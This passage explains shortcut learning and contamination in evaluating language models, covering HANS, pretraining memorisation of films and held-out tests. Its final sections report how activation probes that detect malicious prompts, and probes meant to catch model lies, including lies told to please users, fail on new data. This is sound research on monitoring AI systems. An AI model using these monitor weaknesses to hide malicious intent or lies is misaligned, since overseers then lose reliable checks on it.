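Data can also contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI test pairs and found that BERT and two similar models did no better than always choosing the most common label. This is some evidence that they didn't rely on the hypothesis alone. But the models had trained on complete pairs, so removing the premise may have disrupted their predictions even if they used clues in the hypothesis when the premise was present.

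### Passing a test after training for it

Adding counterexamples to the training data weakens a shortcut but can introduce another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added most kinds of HANS pairs to BERT's training data but left out a few, including pairs with a passive premise and a hypothesis that follows from it, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT got none of these right. It had trained on passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, so it had probably learned to treat a passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow. A high score on HANS after training on similar pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to judge whether a hypothesis follows from its premise.

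All these tests require someone to suspect the shortcut first. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically, checks them statistically and then trains the classifier to rely on them less. It raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, while lowering its accuracy on MNLI by about one point. But 54.3% is barely better than guessing, and the standard deviation over three runs was 19 points.

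### Editing the input, and newer models

Developers can also edit a text and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name should not change the predicted sentiment of a review, while replacing "superb" with "dreadful" usually should. This test works on both familiar and unseen movies.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compared newer language models with RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) trained on MNLI. It deleted all nouns from the sentence pairs, which removes much of the information needed for the task, and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained.

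| Model | MNLI accuracy, unedited | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% |

RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on complete pairs but lost the least without nouns, which suggests that some of its success came from patterns specific to MNLI. The newer models seem to depend more on the content of the sentences, though they still kept a third to a half of their advantage over guessing when the nouns were removed. But on RTE, another inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19% of its advantage, while GPT-4o kept 48%.

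The remaining words can also support a legitimate guess, so a model that stays above chance isn't necessarily using a shortcut. The edit may also change how often a model gives each answer. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs, up from 38%. The table corrects for such shifts in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure would have been 22% instead of 49%.

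Word overlap may still matter for large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on inferences involving metaphors and found that they tended to do worse when the two sentences were longer or had fewer words in common. This is only a correlation between datasets, and pairs with little overlap may be harder for other reasons. A test like HANS would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the overlap high while changing the correct answer.

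## What counts as unseen for a pretrained language model?

Even if a movie is missing from a classifier's labeled training data, the underlying language model may have processed text about it during pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. A group-disjoint split controls only the later training on labeled examples, so a high score on held-out movies may still depend on what the model learned in pretraining about people's opinions of those movies.

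### Four cases

| | Movie in the labeled training data | Movie kept out of the labeled training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model read about it in pretraining | Labels and pretraining can both reveal its reputation. | Only pretraining can reveal its reputation. |
| Model never read about it | Only the labels can reveal its reputation. | Nothing but the review itself can help. |

A group-disjoint split puts every test movie in the right-hand column, but it doesn't tell the developer which row a movie belongs in.

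The effect can be large. In the earlier worked example, the classifier with both cues scored 90% on familiar movies and 75% on new ones. If pretraining has taught it the reputations of 80% of the held-out movies, it will score 87% on movies its developer believes are new, the weighted average of 90% and 75%. The split gap shrinks from 15 points to 3, and GU rises from 83% to 97%, although the classifier reads reviews no better than before.

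If most reviews of admired films in the labeled training data are positive, the model can learn to predict sentiment from a film's reputation, then apply that rule to any held-out film covered in its pretraining data. This helps with reviews of old classics but not with reviews of a film that opens next month.

Many people now use a language model as a classifier without training it on labeled reviews. They write a prompt asking whether a review is positive or negative, and paste in the review. No movie then has labeled training reviews, so a random split and a group-disjoint split measure the same thing, and finding no difference between their scores is no evidence that the model isn't using movies' reputations. The split still matters if the prompt includes labeled examples, because one of them could be about the test movie. It also matters if the developer picks the best of several prompts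 by their scores on sample reviews. Otherwise, the useful comparison is between movies that were covered in the model's pretraining text and movies that weren't.

*LogitTrace* (2025) notes that there is usually no way to verify whether a test item was in a modern model's training data, so researchers have to infer it from what the model can recall.

### Have models read the test reviews?

The *Large Movie Review Dataset* keeps its training and test films apart, but both halves are public, so a language model's pretraining data may include the test reviews. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the pretraining data contain only the test texts, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the answers. The second is generally worse because the model can memorize the answers.

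Two tests from 2023 checked whether GPT-4 had seen these reviews, with different results. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) gave the model the dataset's name and a review's label and opening, then asked it to complete the review. Human judges compared the completions with the originals for ten reviews from each half of the dataset, and found close enough matches for the training half but not the test half.

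Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, asked models to recognize a review instead of reciting it. Each question offered the original review, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". Because models tend to favor certain answer positions, Golchin and Surdeanu first ran the quiz without any originals, then put the originals in positions that the model had rarely chosen. They estimated that GPT-4 had seen about 82% of 100 test reviews, GPT-3.5 between 46% and 55%, and Llama 2 between 4% and 14%. Yet GPT-4 couldn't complete any of the 100 reviews from its opening, so failure to recite a review is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it.

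The 82% may be too high, because GPT-4 wrote the altered versions and might have picked out the original as the one it hadn't written. Golchin and Surdeanu checked the quiz on data that the models could not have seen, and the contamination it wrongly indicated was at most 5%, but they ran that check only on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The quiz also can't show whether a model remembered a review's label, because every version of the review came with the correct label.

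### What models remember about films and books

A model can know a film's reputation without having read the test review. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films, none later than 1963. They gave three leading models the title, year and question, but not the film. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have beaten guessing partly by picking the most plausible answer, but they did best on topics that people often discuss online, such as symbolism, and worse on visual details.

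*Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o had memorized contents of MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million ratings of 3,883 films that gives each film an arbitrary number. Given only a film's number, GPT-4o returned the exact title 81% of the time. The rate was 89% for the most popular fifth of films and 64% for the least popular fifth, so testing on obscure films reduces the problem of memorization but doesn't remove it.

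Models seem to have memorized much less about individual viewers. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave three other models all but the last film in a MovieLens user's history, and the models produced the last film for only 0.03% to 0.22% of users. Di Palma and colleagues got 9% from GPT-4o with a different prompt. If the same pattern holds for reviews, a model will more often have learned a film's general reputation than what one person wrote about it.

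GPT-4o's first film recommendation was also right for far more MovieLens users than the smaller GPT-4o mini's (28% compared with 3%). Di Palma and colleagues attribute such differences partly to memory, since GPT-4o mini could return only 8% of the dataset's titles. But larger models are usually better at most tasks. Llama 3.3 70B returned half as many titles as Llama 3.1 405B and still made better recommendations, so recall of the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

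To test whether models had memorized a book, *Speak, Memory* (2023) removed a character's name from a passage and asked them to fill it in, a task on which people score 0%. GPT-4 had memorized many books still in copyright. GPT models were better at estimating when a book was first published, and how much time passed in a scene, if they had memorized the book. A score on famous novels would therefore overstate how well they date little-known ones.

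### Does changing a name change the answer?

Researchers can test the effect of memory more directly by changing only the names in a text. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) took tasks based on television shows, films and novels and replaced the characters' names with names from another culture, so that Sheldon might become Jie Zhang. The table shows scores on two of the tasks.

| Model | Who is speaking? Original | New names | Character's personality: original | New names |
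|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 32.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.4% | 31.9% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.8% | 29.7% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

Human accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points, so the new names didn't make the questions unanswerable. But that check relied on only three people, and a model may also do worse because Chinese names fit oddly into American dialogue. The difference between the tasks is more informative. Memory of a script can directly reveal who spoke a line, while a judgment about personality depends more on the passage. Sentiment classification is probably closer to the personality task, because most reviews contain the reviewer's opinion.

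Names in a text can change a classifier's predictions about its tone. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, tested widely used classifiers on tweets after making small changes to the names in them. The largest changes caused by certain country names were 23% for predictions of hate speech and 60% for predictions of negative emotions such as anger. The predictions also correlated with the probability that the underlying pretrained model assigned to the text, which is consistent with the bias coming from pretraining but doesn't prove it.

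Another way to test whether a model relies on memory is to reword the whole question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) studied six models on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Its memory test flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorized. Most of the models were less accurate when questions were phrased less directly, with a drop of about 20 points in law and ethics. Indirect questions may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

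None of these studies compares sentiment accuracy on films a model learned about in pretraining with accuracy on films it didn't. They show that models have learned about many films and that names can change a classification, but not how much either contributes to a typical score on movie reviews.

### Films released after the training cutoff

The simplest remedy is to test on films made after the developer collected the model's training data, because the model can't have read reviews of them. According to Golchin and Surdeanu, the main practical difficulties are that companies keep updating their models and that someone has to keep collecting new test data. A model that can search the web may also find the reviews during the test.

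Even a new film can be familiar to a pretrained model, because the training data may include its trailer, cast list and years of opinions about earlier films in the series. An original story by little-known filmmakers is therefore a stricter test than a sequel.

A model may also score lower on new films because their reviews are harder to classify, not because it remembers the older ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites a post reporting that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming puzzles from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, but the recent puzzles could simply have been harder.

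A developer can separate the two explanations by testing a second model with a later training cutoff. Suppose the older model scores 92% on old films and 88% on new ones, while the later model, whose training data covers both, scores 94% and 93%. The later model gains two points on old films and five on new ones, so the extra three points may come from training on text about the new films. The remaining point of the older model's four-point drop probably reflects harder reviews. The three-point estimate would be too high if the later model also handled recent slang better.

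### Hiding, swapping and inventing names

Developers who need to use old reviews can mask them by replacing titles, characters and actors with codes such as "Film 12". They can then compare the model's results on the original and masked versions of the same reviews. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for financial news. It scores a sentence such as "We expect Nomura HD's performance to remain firm" with and without the company's name, and treats the difference as bias about the company.

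Even when names are hidden, the remaining text may still reveal them. A review that mentions a sinking ocean liner and a door floating in the water is recognizably about *Titanic*. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) replaced the names of genes with codes and asked a model to rank them as targets for cancer drugs. A mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify one famous gene, KRAS. Hiding the names changed 16% of the model's top 20 genes, but the model found just as many targets of approved drugs.

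Masking can also remove evidence that the classifier should use. "It's no *Godfather*" is a criticism only to someone who knows that people admire *The Godfather*. If a model misreads the masked version, "It's no Film 12", the error doesn't show that the model had relied on the reputation of the film under review. A developer can reduce this problem by masking only the names connected with the film under review.

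*Poli-Bias* (2026) ran into both difficulties when language models judged pairs of texts for bias between countries. The main judge, a Claude model, could still identify both countries in about 10% of pairs when their names were hidden. The study also could not determine whether changes in the scores came from the judge's prejudices or from the loss of useful knowledge. But the changes were small. Agreement between masked and original scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for a repeat of the original test. Any comparison of this kind needs such a repeat, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

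Replacing names with other names keeps the sentences natural, but the new names can have reputations of their own. Jiang and Ferraro replaced names with codes, other names from the same culture, or names from another culture, then asked models to identify the source of a passage. Names from another culture reduced recognition the most.

Invented names avoid the reputations of real people, but they may still suggest a nationality or resemble a real name. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), a study of sentiment toward politicians, reports that completely neutral names were difficult to invent. Developers can try several invented names in each review and check how much the prediction varies.

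Another option is to test what the model learned about the cases in pretraining and remove the most familiar ones. Bamman and colleagues discarded 151 of their questions so that the three models scored about 25% on the rest without seeing the films. Five other models then scored between 20% and 27%, so the filter also worked for models that weren't used to build it. For reviews, a developer could have a model predict each film's reception from its title and drop the films it gets right. That would leave too many films whose reception surprised people, so it is safer to report accuracy separately for the films the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

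### Prompts from datasets the probe has never seen

The group can also be an entire dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tested probes that detect malicious prompts, which are written to make a language model break its rules. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. The training and test data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets for the main evaluation, leaving 17.

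Ordinary five-fold cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both training and test data. For comparison, Fomin trained on 16 of the 17 datasets at a time and tested on the one left out.

The main score is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of malicious prompts a probe catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, the probe therefore ranked 4 in the wrong order in cross-validation and 88 on held-out datasets. The AUC dropped by 8.4 points between cross-validation and held-out datasets on this model, 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

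Accuracy also falls. One dataset consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a test set, while a probe trained without any Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Across the six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

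Part of the AUC gap may come from combining the results. AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only malicious prompts, so Fomin pooled the predictions of all 17 probes, whose best thresholds varied widely. A malicious prompt can then rank below a harmless one just because a different probe scored it. The varying thresholds are still a weakness in practice, since anyone who uses a probe on new data has to choose the threshold in advance.

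### Recognizing the dataset

A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The classifier was 89.1% accurate when it used the raw activations, as the main probe did.

Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts just by recognizing the dataset, much as with news outlets. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of labels. Those datasets may have their own writing styles, or their makers may have defined "malicious" differently.

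Even the held-out datasets weren't completely new. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. The language models may also have read some of these public datasets in pretraining. Both overlaps would tend to make the scores on held-out datasets too high.

Training on a related dataset can help a probe on a held-out one, just as training on earlier films in a series helps a review classifier on a later film. On two datasets of harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when he held out both.

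### Which features survive?

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on all the data, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in the full probe, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's *coefficient retention* is

rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and its lowest weight after removing any one dataset is 1.8, its retention is 0.9. If removing one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, its retention is 0.03. Retention is negative if removing a dataset makes the feature count toward the opposite label.

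Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple check of where a feature is active would have missed them.

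Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because retraining can move weight between features that carry similar information without changing the predictions. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven repairs

Fomin also tried seven ways to improve results on held-out datasets. All but the last were on Llama-3.1-8B.

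| Repair | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that predicts the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give them somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of prompts | −0.8 |
| Balance the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

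None of the attempts came close to closing the gap. The most informative failure was removing 16 directions (weighted combinations of the activations) that identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identified the dataset must also have helped the probe detect malicious prompts. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another.

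These results fit Bouvier and colleagues' earlier warning that hiding the group can do harm. They don't rule out every repair, because the seven tested did not include training on triplets, which helped BERT with new news outlets. That method needs sources that contain both labels, and in most of these datasets each source has only one.

### Probes for truth and lies

Researchers have found similar failures in probes trained to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statements. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four. But the probes did poorly on lies told to please the user, and on a dataset where the user expected false statements. In ordinary data, true statements are usually also the expected ones, so a probe can succeed by detecting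 what the user expects. Testing on data that reverses the expectation reveals this shortcut, as HANS did for the word-overlap rule.

*Did you lie?* (2026) reports results for two kinds of lie detector. One, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, classifies the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. The other is a probe of the model's activations. On Liars' Bench, a later collection of lies from many settings, both kinds had a balanced accuracy near 50% in many of the settings. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 50% is chance level.

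More training data may not help if all of it contains the same accidental cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight existing probes, including one trained on 129,776 responses. The probes differed most in their mix of training data, which affected how well they could separate lying from unrelated concepts.

How well a probe works also depends on where the statements come from. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used more realistic sentences than earlier studies and partly confirmed their finding that activations reveal whether a statement is false. They found it harder to get probes to work on text the models had generated themselves, which is the text a user would need them for.

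A test on new examples from the same dataset can miss all of these failures. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that check whether a model's source documents support its answer. Their training and test examples don't overlap, but the same labeling rules apply to both. The paper acknowledges that a good score therefore can't show whether the probes detect unsupported answers or have learned the habits of one set of annotators.
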